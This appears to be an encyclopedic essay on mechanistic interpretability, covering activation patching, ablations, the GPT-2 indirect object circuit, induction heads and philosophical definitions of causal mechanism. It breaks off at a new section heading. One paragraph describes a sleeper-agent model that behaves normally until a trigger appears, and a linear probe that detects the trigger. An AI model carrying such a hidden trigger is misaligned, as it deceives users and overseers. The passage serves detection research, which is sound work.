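# Mechanistic interpretability as the search for causal mechanisms: limits, critiques and missed opportunities

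## Networks, interventions and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the causal mechanisms inside it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. An automatic training process, not a programmer, sets its constants, called weights, so engineers can look up every number in a language model and still be unable to say why it gave one answer instead of another. Researchers measure the inner parts of the network and change them to observe the effects. They usually conclude that a particular part of the network causes a particular behaviour. What do the experiments behind such claims show?

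In their survey *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) ask whether a chatbot that refuses a request is relying on an internal concept of toxicity or on a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. Two models that differ in this way might refuse exactly the same test prompts, but only the one that relies on the concept is likely to behave well on untested prompts. To tell them apart, a researcher has to specify what the word "causes" leaves open: which part of the model is changed, to what value, on which inputs, and how the effect is measured.

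### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the work concerns transformers, the network design behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, the list has 768 entries. The vector at each token position then passes through a stack of layers, twelve in GPT-2 small. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it.

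Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a shared communication channel in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety. Because the layers only add to it, the final vector equals the original token vector plus everything the layers contributed (leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation). This makes it feasible to ask how much any one part contributed.

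Within a layer, attention heads carry information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it, then brings over a weighted mixture of their information. The weights depend on how well a "query" vector at the receiving position matches a "key" vector at each source position, and a "value" vector at the source determines what the head carries across. When a position gets a large weight, researchers say the head "attends" to it. GPT-2 small has twelve heads in each layer, 144 in all. The rest of the layer is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which transforms each position separately. A neuron is a single entry in one of the model's vectors, so its output is one number. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher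 probability that the token comes next.

A component is any part of the network that researchers can read or change separately, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer. A component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input.

A network's computation graph has an arrow wherever the output of one component feeds into another. It is already a complete causal graph. As Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, it fully explains how any valid input becomes an output. Few sciences have this advantage. A medical researcher has to guess at what happens between a drug and a recovery, whereas someone studying GPT-2 can list every intermediate step, set any of them to any value and repeat the run exactly.

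The graph is too large for anyone to read. The 144 heads alone form 9,504 pairs in which a head in an earlier layer can influence one in a later layer, even without counting neurons or token positions. An explanation therefore has to be a much smaller graph. Its nodes are mediators, meaning intermediate units through which the input influences the output. Researchers must choose these mediators and show that the rest can be left out.

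### Probes and the case for intervening

Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers often studied the insides of language models with probes, small classifiers trained to predict some property of the text from a network's activations. To study grammatical number, for instance, a researcher collects activations at the subject noun of many sentences, labels each one singular or plural, and trains a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain information about number.

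That evidence is correlational and does not establish a causal claim. Later layers may never use the information, which can be a leftover from earlier processing. The probe may depend on some other property that correlates with the labels. A sufficiently complex probe can also learn the task itself, whatever the network does. To check for this last problem, Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy on them from its accuracy on the real ones. However, this check does not test whether the network uses what the probe found.

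Correlation is sometimes enough. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. A simple linear detector on the model's activations separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones, scoring above 99% on a standard measure of detection. Such a detector works as long as the signal is present, whatever effect the signal has on the model's later computation.

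Learning what a signal does requires changing it. An intervention sets an activation to a value it would not have taken on the given input, then runs the rest of the network. Researchers interpret such experiments with causal mediation analysis, a framework from causal inference, the branch of statistics behind clinical trials. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) explains the framework with the example of a patient who gives up tobacco. The mediator is the way the patient used to take nicotine, whether by smoking, patch or gum, and the analysis measures how much of the effect on health passes through it.

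*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig et al., 2020) had brought the idea to language models a year earlier. It treated neurons and attention heads as mediators of gender bias, such as a preference for "she" over "he" after a sentence opening about a nurse. Finlayson and colleagues then applied the method, neuron by neuron, to subject-verb agreement. Using 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures, they found that GPT-2 has two distinct mechanisms for agreement, one of which is active only when the subject and verb are adjacent.

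### Activation patching, step by step

The simplest worked example, which Mueller uses, also involves subject-verb agreement. A model should prefer "is" to "are" after "The manager", and "are" to "is" after "The managers". Suppose a researcher suspects that a particular attention head passes on whether the subject is singular or plural.

1. Run "The managers" through the network and store the head's activation.
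2. Run "The manager" and record a measure of the output. Here it is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".
3. Run "The manager" again, but overwrite the head's activation with the stored one. Every later component computes as usual from the altered values.
4. Record the measure again and compare.

This is activation patching. The quantity that comes out of it is the head's indirect effect, the change in a chosen output measure when one intervenes on a single intermediate component:

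IE = m(V = v | x) − m(do(V = v′) | x)

The input x is "The manager", V is the component, v is its natural activation, v′ is the replacement, and m is the measure. The word "do" marks a value that the experimenter imposes.

If, for example, the logit difference is 4.0 in the ordinary run and falls to 1.0 after the patch, the indirect effect is 4.0 − 1.0 = 3.0. A difference of 4.0 makes "is" about 55 times as probable as "are", and a difference of 1.0 makes it a little under three times as probable. Because "is" remains more probable after the patch, a researcher who recorded only which word was more probable would see no effect.

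It also helps to compare the head's effect with the effect of changing the whole input. Suppose that replacing "The manager" with "The managers" takes the measure from 4.0 to −4.0 (again an invented figure). The total effect is then 8.0, so the head's 3.0 is sizeable, though the effects of separate components need not add up to the total. Patching the entire residual stream after some layer, at every position, reproduces the total effect exactly, because all the information has to pass through it. This is true of every transformer, so the result does not help locate the mechanism.

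A result of 3.0 would mean that, for this pair of sentences, the head's activation differs in a way that later components turn into a weaker preference for "is". Researchers could not tell from this number what the head computes, or whether the head would matter if "by the door" came between the noun and the verb. They usually average over many pairs, which reduces the influence of unusual sentences but still doesn't show what the head computes. Changing the measure, m, is one way to learn more about this. Mueller and colleagues note that m can be any single number, including the activation of another component, so a researcher who has found one important head can then test which earlier heads influence it.

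### Zero, mean and patching ablations

The indirect effect depends on the replacement value v′ as well as on the component. Often the intervention is meant only to remove whatever information the component holds, in which case it is called an ablation.

The crudest version, zero ablation, sets the activation to zero. Mueller considers this unprincipled for most components because zero has no special meaning for them. A neuron's usual activation may be far from zero, and later layers may depend on it. Mean ablation replaces the component's activation with its average over a sample of text. This removes what varies across the sample and keeps what is constant, so what is removed depends on the sample. Patching ablation takes the activation from another input, ideally one that differs in a single respect, as in the example of the managers. This changes only the information that differs between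 the two inputs.

These procedures can pick out different components. Mueller and colleagues imagine a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make "is" less probable relative to "are" in sentences about a dog, but studying the neuron would not explain how the model handles agreement in general. Zero and mean ablations tend to catch most of the relevant components along with many irrelevant ones. Patching from a carefully matched input is more precise but misses more, because it can only detect components that are sensitive to the difference between the two inputs. A claim that a component "matters" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement value.

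### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Repeated experiments of this kind can yield a circuit, a subgraph of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular task. Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the best-known example in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023. They believed their work was the most detailed attempt so far to reverse-engineer a complete behaviour of a transformer language model. The model they studied, GPT-2 small, was already tiny by 2022 standards.

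In indirect object identification, a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such prompts from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Researchers still use the task, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) lists its advantages: the answer is a single token, the prompts vary along controlled dimensions, and earlier work provides circuits for comparison.

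One way to solve it is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. To see whether the model does something similar, the team worked backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. Ordinary patching alters what a head sends to everything after it, whereas path patching alters only what reaches one chosen receiver directly, while all the other heads keep their original activations. The replacement activations came from sentences on the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name occurred twice.

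When the team took the logits as receiver, three late heads stood out. These heads attend from the end of the sentence to the names, giving the correct one 0.59 of their attention on average, and they copy what they attend to. In a separate test of copying, the name given to one of these heads was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The team called them name mover heads. They then took the name movers' queries as receiver and found four more heads, which they called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, "John". Patching these four shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Tracing back one more step led to heads that detect the repetition of "John". The full circuit has 26 heads.

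| Heads | Number | Role in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Do the same by way of the position after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
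| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when researchers ablate the name movers |

Much of the information passed along this chain is about the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from altered sentences that reversed either the cue from the name's identity or the cue from its position. Reversing the identity cue alone cut the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77. Reversing the position cue alone cut it to −0.99, which means "John" had the higher logit. The name movers therefore avoid the repeated name more by where it appears than by which name it is. A list of important heads would not have shown that they work together in this way.

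To test how well the circuit explains the model's behaviour, the team ran it on its own by applying a mean ablation to every head outside it. They took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names, because every original prompt repeats a name and a mean over those prompts would have preserved that information. The isolated circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's, retaining 87% of the original performance. This comparison measures the circuit's faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the behaviour of the full network.

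A high score here is weaker evidence than it looks, because a cut-down circuit of thirteen heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the team's 26-head circuit. The team therefore added a test of completeness, in which removing the same set of heads from the circuit and from the full model should affect both equally. The small circuit did badly because the full model had spare heads that could take over. The larger one did well when the team removed heads at random or a whole class at a time, but a deliberate search for difficult sets found some that left a gap of 3.09, almost the entire effect under study. The larger circuit did better on a test of minimality, since for each of its 26 heads there was some setting in which removing that head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

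The authors reported the failed test themselves, and such a mixed result is normal. According to Barez and colleagues, few circuits are small, necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in behaviour.

The circuit also led to a prediction. If the model rules out a name because it occurs twice, a second mention of "Mary" should cause errors. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" had no such effect, so the errors are hard to attribute to the added length. The researchers conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

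Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 heads leaves out the MLPs, which they did not intervene on in their circuit experiments. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task. The circuit therefore describes how information moves between positions while the rest of the model keeps running. It also covers only fifteen templates, and how well it holds for other wordings is a separate question.

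In 2022 a search like this took much manual work. Conmy and colleagues automated part of it in 2023 with a program that patches connections one at a time and deletes those that hardly affect the measure. Researchers have also moved to smaller units than the attention head. Many of these come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to reconstruct an activation vector accurately by combining as few items as possible from a large dictionary, which it also learns. People often find these items easier to interpret than neurons, but Mueller and colleagues class the method as correlational. Like a probe, it suggests what an activation may represent, but researchers have to intervene on an item to find out whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

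## What counts as a causal-mechanism explanation

Sparse autoencoders are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, yet on their own they establish only correlations. Whether such work belongs in the field depends on what "mechanistic" means, and researchers use the word in at least four ways. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish them:

- narrow technical: research that seeks to understand neural networks through their causal mechanisms
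- broad technical: any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights
- narrow cultural: any research that comes from the mechanistic interpretability community
- broad cultural: any research on the interpretability of AI, especially of language models

The narrow cultural use classifies papers by their authors, which doesn't help anyone judge an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to the mechanistic interpretability community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or through AI alignment research. This standard counts a probe from an AI safety group as mechanistic but excludes an identical probe from a computational linguistics department. The broad cultural use doesn't help either, because it includes both probes and all other interpretability research.

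Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical definition of mechanistic interpretability covers research that discovers causal mechanisms explaining all or part of the change from input to output, at the level of intermediate representations. Testing a model only through its inputs and outputs doesn't qualify, because it doesn't examine those representations. Describing how a model represents something, or which inputs activate a neuron, doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't establish causation. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, use nearly the same test in 2026, requiring mechanistic work to engage with a model's internals and to make causal claims by intervening.

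That still leaves open what a causal mechanism is. Philosophers have given several answers, and explaining a network would involve quite different work under each.

### Chains, functions, interventions and organised parts

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis defined an event E as causally dependent on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. He extended the idea to causal chains, in which intermediate events connect C to E. In 2000 he widened it to include influence on how or when an event occurs. This version suits neural networks better, because an intervention on a network usually shifts a score rather than making an output appear or vanish.

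Mueller and colleagues define a mechanism as a causal chain from cause to effect, following the philosopher Wesley Salmon and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, a researcher would have to show that the repeated "John" changes the duplicate token heads, that these heads change the S-inhibition heads, and so on up to the output. Wang and colleagues did roughly this, working backwards from the output. But a researcher could establish every link in the chain without knowing what any of the heads computes.

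Pearl and Joseph Halpern, another computer scientist, work with causal models, which consist of variables and the functions that relate them. Saphra and Wiegreffe follow this tradition in treating a mechanism as a function that turns some of the variables, the causes, into others, the effects. Take the attention head that was suspected of passing on whether a subject is singular or plural. Let N be the number of the subject noun, H the head's activation, and D the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are". With the rest of the sentence fixed, the account has the form:

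H = f(N)

D = g(H, U)

U stands for everything else in the network that affects D. In the invented example, activation patching gave two values of g, 4.0 with the head's natural activation and 1.0 with the activation from "The managers". To know g, a researcher would also need its values for other activations, such as one halfway between these two or the one from "The sheep", which could be singular or plural. A researcher who knew g could predict the effect of activations that nobody has tried.

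Philosophers often combine James Woodward's interventionism, an account of causation, with an account of mechanisms. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2024) applies interventionism to neural networks. On this account, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. Path patching comes close to testing for this because it freezes the other heads. Ordinary activation patching lets the rest of the network respond, so X may affect Y through other components. Whether the effect is direct or indirect, a single successful intervention can establish a cause, which makes this the easiest of the accounts to satisfy.

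The philosophers known as the new mechanists based their account of explanation on biology and neuroscience. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) sets out their views and applies them to neural networks (XAI is short for explainable AI). In 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces a phenomenon, from setup conditions to an end state. William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen likewise say that scientists should identify a mechanism's parts, work out what each part does, and determine how their organisation produces the phenomenon. They call this "explaining why by explaining how". On this view, a list of influential heads in a language model identifies some parts, but an explanation must also show what each head does and how the heads work together to produce the model's behaviour.

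Finding out how a mechanism's parts are organised can take separate experiments. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a 2016 study of mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in a region found in both brain hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain its activity alone, the two sides might hold the same information redundantly, or each might depend on the other. When the researchers briefly silenced one side, activity there was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. They needed both results to conclude that either side can maintain the activity and that one can restore it in the other.

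Rabiza's clearest example of a successful explanation of a neural network is a 2021 study by Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI of how an image classifier detects curves. They traced the curve-detecting neurons back through the first five convolutional layers, sorted the neurons into families, and drew a diagram of how simple edge detectors combine into lines and then curves. Then they took a blank network and set its weights by hand to follow the diagram. Its artificial curve detectors responded to test images much as the trained ones did. Being able to rebuild part of a network from a description is good evidence that the description leaves out little that matters. It is much stronger evidence than an ablation gives, because a researcher can disable part of a network without knowing how it works.

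Craver goes further and holds that a complete mechanistic explanation specifies every causally relevant part and operation, without gaps or placeholders. By that standard a neural network may not count as a mechanism, because it is an abstract computation that different hardware can carry out. Rabiza replies that explanations of networks can be "mechanism sketches", which deliberately leave out the physical details. This seems reasonable for most purposes. An account of how GPT-2 small avoids repeating "John" need not mention voltages, but an explanation of why a model runs badly on a phone would have to include the hardware.

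New mechanists have a general reason for ending an explanation at some level of detail. An explanation of a heart refers to muscle cells, and another field explains the cells. Machamer, Darden and Craver say that explanations "bottom out" in components that a discipline regards as unproblematic. Interpretability researchers can treat matrix multiplication this way. It is much less clear whether they can treat a whole attention head or MLP the same way, and the answer determines what they count as a gap in an explanation.

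### The end-to-end requirement

Some researchers want a stricter definition than the narrow technical one, requiring a mechanistic explanation to give a complete causal pathway from the model's inputs to its outputs through intermediate representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this requirement to work by Atticus Geiger and colleagues and to the 2024 version of Mueller and colleagues' survey. They add that it excludes most early work in mechanistic interpretability and that few researchers have adopted it.

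A causal-mechanism explanation should cover a computation from input to output, because a gap at either end limits what researchers can predict about new prompts. Such predictions are a large part of what people want from an explanation. If researchers know what an attention head does with a certain signal but not what produces the signal, they can't say which inputs will trigger that behavior. If they don't know what happens after the head, they can't say whether later layers amplify its contribution or cancel it.

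However, "complete" can mean either that one path has no missing steps or that the explanation includes every path that matters to the output. Barez and colleagues warn that a researcher may find a real causal pathway without finding all the others, and so be unable to tell whether it is sufficient. Wang and colleagues' circuit, for example, runs from the names in the prompt to the logits but leaves out the MLPs, which the task also needs.

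If an explanation must cover the whole path, partial results no longer count as mechanistic. Work in biology rarely meets that standard on the first attempt. The early circuits papers all fail it, so it also does little to separate the better papers from the worse.

### Ayonrinde and Jaburi's four conditions

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give the most explicit definition so far in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They count an explanation as valid if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Part of this definition is that the causal chain has no gaps.

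A model-level explanation covers only the neural network, which takes in tokens and gives a probability for each possible next token. It leaves out the surrounding software, which samples from those probabilities, calls tools or runs the model repeatedly. Explaining an assistant's answer by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is therefore not mechanistic interpretability. The authors concede that this restriction reflects the history of the field, and that someone could look for the causal mechanisms of a whole system. The restriction is a drawback because people mostly deal with systems. Barez and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, whereas many behaviours of interest unfold over a long stretch of text.

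An ontic explanation refers to real entities. The explanation that the aether pushed a bottle, which then pushed a pen off a desk, has causes and steps but is not ontic, because there is no aether. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's example from machine learning is a 2023 account of why some networks come to generalise, which relies on a hypothesised measure of circuit efficiency.

Attention heads are clearly real parts of a network. It is harder to tell whether the features that researchers extract from activations are real, because nobody designed them or can look them up. To justify believing in them, the authors adapt the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at each layer, and interventions on those activations have the expected results, this success would be an extraordinary coincidence unless the explanation were roughly true.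 The argument is fair as long as no rival explanation predicts the same things equally well.

The causal-mechanistic condition requires a continuous series of steps from cause to effect, with no unexplained gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast it with three other kinds of explanation:

| Kind of explanation | Their example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical | Ice cream sales are higher on days with more shark attacks | Any cause, such as hot weather |
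| By purpose | The heart exists to pump blood | How the chambers, valves and muscles do it |
| By general law | A metal rod expands when heated because all metals do | The atoms, which vibrate more and move further apart |

All of these have counterparts in interpretability. "This neuron is active on French text" is a statistical explanation. "This head is for tracking the subject" gives a purpose, but readers can easily mistake it for a mechanism because it sounds like a description of what the head does.

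A falsifiable explanation yields predictions that could turn out wrong. Wang and colleagues' explanation, for example, implied that a second mention of "Mary" would cause errors.

An explanation can satisfy these conditions and still be false, since a wrong account of a circuit may refer to real heads and make testable predictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want "explanatory faithfulness", which means that the steps in the explanation closely match the model's activations at each layer. Faithfulness in the usual sense compares only the final behaviour. They say that the explanation of a reverse-engineered network for modular arithmetic meets the stronger standard, but that other explanations do less well when researchers check them layer by layer.

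### Induction heads as a test case

An induction head completes a repeated pattern. If a text contains some token A followed by B, and A later appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers:

1. When the model processes B, a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it. This adds to B's vector a record that A came before.
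2. When the model reaches the second A, a head in a later layer, the induction head proper, forms a query that matches tokens with the record "came after A". It therefore attends to B.
3. The induction head copies information about B to the current position, which raises the logit of B.

The order matters because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, B and the second A have no information in common at the start, so a later head would have nothing to match until an earlier one had made the record. To study this in isolation, the authors trained a small transformer to label an item after seeing earlier pairs of items and labels. It had two layers with one attention head each, and no MLPs, since the task didn't need them.

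This is a good explanation by the new mechanists' standard because it identifies the parts, what each does, and why they have to work in that order. Saphra and Wiegreffe also use induction heads as their example of the narrow technical definition, but they say that the heads fail the end-to-end requirement. Given the text "ABABA", a researcher would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the earlier "B" to predicting it. The two-head explanation partly answers the first question with the record in the first step, and the second with the copying in the third. That may be nearly the whole answer in a transformer with only two heads, but in a large model it leaves out dozens of other components that act before, between and after these heads.

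How far induction heads meet even the looser causal definitions depends on the experiments. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding* notes that the evidence for their importance in large models is mostly behavioural. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tested eight small open models by intervention. Each model had a head that attended in the way that defines an induction head, with scores between 0.87 and 0.98, against about 0.01 for a random head. The study then set the output of the highest-scoring head to zero and measured how well the model could still copy a repeated sequence, and did the same with 24 random heads for comparison. Zeroing the induction head impaired copying significantly more than zeroing random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family.

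They also ablated the MLP in the same layer, which did at least as much damage as ablating the head. In Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven because an MLP is a whole block and a head is a fraction of one, and zero ablation is a crude test. Still, the result fits their cautious conclusion that induction circuits contribute to this kind of copying, but it doesn't show that attention matters more than the MLPs. Ablating a head can barely change what the model does, even when the head matches the textbook pattern almost perfectly.

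### Probes, features, input methods and the full graph

A successful linear probe shows only that a model's activations carry information about a property. This is one of three conditions for representation that Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The other two are that the model uses the information and that patching in activations from another input can make the model misrepresent the property. A probe becomes part of a causal study once a researcher uses the direction it found to intervene on the model.

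The same goes for a sparse autoencoder feature, an item in the autoencoder's learned dictionary. In a 2023 study that Rabiza describes, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for Hebrew text, legal language and DNA sequences. A blinded human evaluator found the features much easier to interpret than the neurons. That result concerns what the features correlate with, but the researchers also activated features artificially and saw predictable changes in the output, which is evidence that those features have causal effects. Success with some features doesn't show that the rest are causal, and Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory.

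By contrast, LIME, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes many small changes to an input, such as deleting words, and records how the prediction changes. It then fits a simple model that gives each word a weight. The changes to the input are interventions, so the result has a claim to be causal. But LIME does not intervene inside the network, so two models with entirely different mechanisms could get the same weights.

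A saliency map colours an image by how sensitive the model's prediction is to each pixel. The basic version uses the gradient of the prediction, which measures the effect of a tiny change to each pixel. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" partly to distinguish the study of circuits from such maps, which show which parts of an image influence the prediction but not how the network processes them. Barez and colleagues add that some versions are insensitive to the model's parameters, which makes them doubtful explanations of that model.

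The remaining case is the network's full computation graph with all its weights. The table applies each definition to the six cases, assuming that nobody has yet intervened on what the probe or the sparse autoencoder found.

| Definition | Induction heads | Linear probe | Autoencoder feature | LIME | Saliency map | Full graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad technical: describes internals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
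| Narrow technical: causes among internal representations | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Woodward: an intervention changes the effect | Yes, in some models | No | No | For inputs | For tiny changes to inputs | Yes |
| Lewis and Salmon: a causal chain | Part of one | No | No | Only its two ends | No | Yes |
| Halpern and Pearl: functions from causes to effects | Some of them | No | No | A rough fit from input to output | No | Yes |
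| New mechanists: organised parts and activities | Yes | No | A possible part | No | No | Parts without roles |
| End-to-end path | Gaps remain | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Four conditions | Gaps remain | No | No | No | No | Apparently |

The full graph does best, which is awkward, because it is the thing that needed explaining.

### Why causal completeness is not enough

Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss a version of this problem that they call the "straightforward explanation". One can write down every step of the network's computation for any input. This record is true and complete, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. For the sentence about Mary and John, the record for GPT-2 small would contain more than a billion multiplications, and no one would learn from it why the model prefers "Mary".

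The full graph lacks selection, whereas most human explanations leave out nearly everything. Asked why a window broke, people mention the ball and not the chemistry of glass. Saphra and Wiegreffe, drawing on psychology, say that people usually keep the causes closest to the outcome. Because researchers can intervene at any depth in a neural network, they can use causal abstraction, which means looking for a simpler causal model that is faithful to the detailed one, instead of keeping only the last few steps.

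Mueller and colleagues propose four criteria for choosing what to keep in an explanation: sparsity (using as little of the computation graph as possible), generality (holding over the widest range of data), selectivity (covering the phenomenon of interest and little else) and faithfulness to the original model. These criteria conflict with each other. The full graph, for example, is perfectly faithful and as general as possible, but it has no sparsity or selectivity. A researcher can therefore at best find an explanation that cannot be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another.

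The authors mention in a footnote that someone could treat the entire network as a single node. The explanation "the input causes the network's state, which causes the output" has only one mediator and holds for every input, but it is uninformative. For this reason they ask for the fewest non-trivial causes. This criterion depends heavily on what counts as non-trivial, and they give no measure of that.

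In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate the question of whether an explanation is valid from the question of whether it is good. Among the qualities they look for in a good explanation is that it should be "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. They score an explanation E as follows:

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E)

The first term measures the explanation's accuracy, and k measures its complexity. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit to it would raise the score. The full graph predicts the data perfectly, so its first term is zero, the highest possible value, but its k is enormous. If the measure of accuracy tolerates small errors, deleting a weight that hardly affects the output would shorten the explanation and barely reduce its accuracy. The score would rise, so the full graph is easy to vary. A great many such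 deletions might produce a circuit. Where to stop depends on how the researcher chooses to measure complexity and how much error they accept, since the formula specifies neither.

These choices depend partly on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that someone who wants guarantees about a model's safety needs more precision than someone who wants to nudge its behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without supposing that only one of these levels is mechanistic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that a network's learned structure provides a unique ideal explanation, which researchers try to recover. Both views still allow that a safety auditor and an engineer may want different accounts of the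 same model, and that either account could be wrong, because the results of an intervention can contradict it whatever its purpose.

### The case for a loose definition

Mueller and colleagues favour the causal definition of a mechanism. They say it makes the field's main goal more precise, namely to recover a causal graph that explains how a model performs a given task. But a footnote in the 2026 journal version of their survey defines mechanistic interpretability as any study that aims to understand, explain or modify a network's behaviour by studying its internal components. They use "causal interpretability" for studies that intervene on a model's inputs or its representations. Under these definitions, a sparse autoencoder counts only as mechanistic interpretability and LIME only as causal interpretability.

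Barez and colleagues are also inconsistent. They require interventions, but then define mechanistic interpretability as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour, without mentioning interventions.

Researchers who know the strict definition have reasons to keep using a loose one. They need something to intervene on, and descriptive methods often supply it. Researchers could test each attention head in GPT-2 small, but its activations have infinitely many possible directions. A probe or a sparse autoencoder narrows the search. Mueller and colleagues value sparse autoencoders because they can reveal concepts that the researcher hadn't thought to look for. If only the final intervention counted as mechanistic, much of the discovery work would fall outside the field.

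Williams and colleagues extend this argument to the study of behaviour. Philosophers who study how scientists discover mechanisms find that scientists begin by describing the phenomenon carefully. Odd failures and edge cases can rule out some of the algorithms a model might be using before anyone examines its internals. Williams and colleagues also prefer a broad definition because it includes earlier work from language processing and computer vision, which a narrower use of the term tends to leave out.

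A loose definition of "mechanism" can mislead, because readers who see the word in a title will expect a cause. Hu and colleagues describe how neuroscientists found cells that respond to faces and first offered them as an explanation of how the brain represents objects. The field needed decades more work to separate what a cell responds to from whether the brain uses that response and what computation it is part of. Research on image classifiers then repeated the pattern. Researchers found units that responded to recognisable objects, and in 2018 Morcos and colleagues showed that a unit's selectivity is a poor indicator of its importance for the task.

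The two definitions conflict less if they apply to different things. The loose one can define a field of research, where including tools that only suggest hypotheses does no harm, while the strict one is better suited to individual claims. A paper can then belong to mechanistic interpretability without having found a mechanism, as long as its authors don't say they have found one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they attach no value to the label, and they expect some non-mechanistic methods to be useful in practice or as inputs to mechanistic work.

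Hu and colleagues offer a way to match the wording of a claim to the evidence for it. In the agreement example, a researcher whose probe succeeds can say that the activations contain the subject's number. If removing that information changes the verb, the researcher can add that the model uses it. To say that a particular head carries the number from the noun to the verb, the researcher has to predict which later components an intervention will change and which it will leave unchanged, and then test the prediction. To call the result a mechanism, the researcher has to do further experiments on several components to find out how each depends on the others.

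## When a network implements an algorithm

A network's full computation graph is a complete causal account, but nobody can read it. A short algorithm such as "add the first two numbers, then add the third" is easy to follow, but it isn't described in terms of neurons, so it is unclear what would make it true of a network that contains thousands of them. Matching outputs are not enough to show that the network implements the algorithm, because many procedures compute the same sum.

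The main formal answer is causal abstraction, a relation between two causal models in which the simpler one predicts the results of matching interventions on the more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025) extended the theory and used it to describe activation patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in the same terms.

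### Two causal models and a map between them

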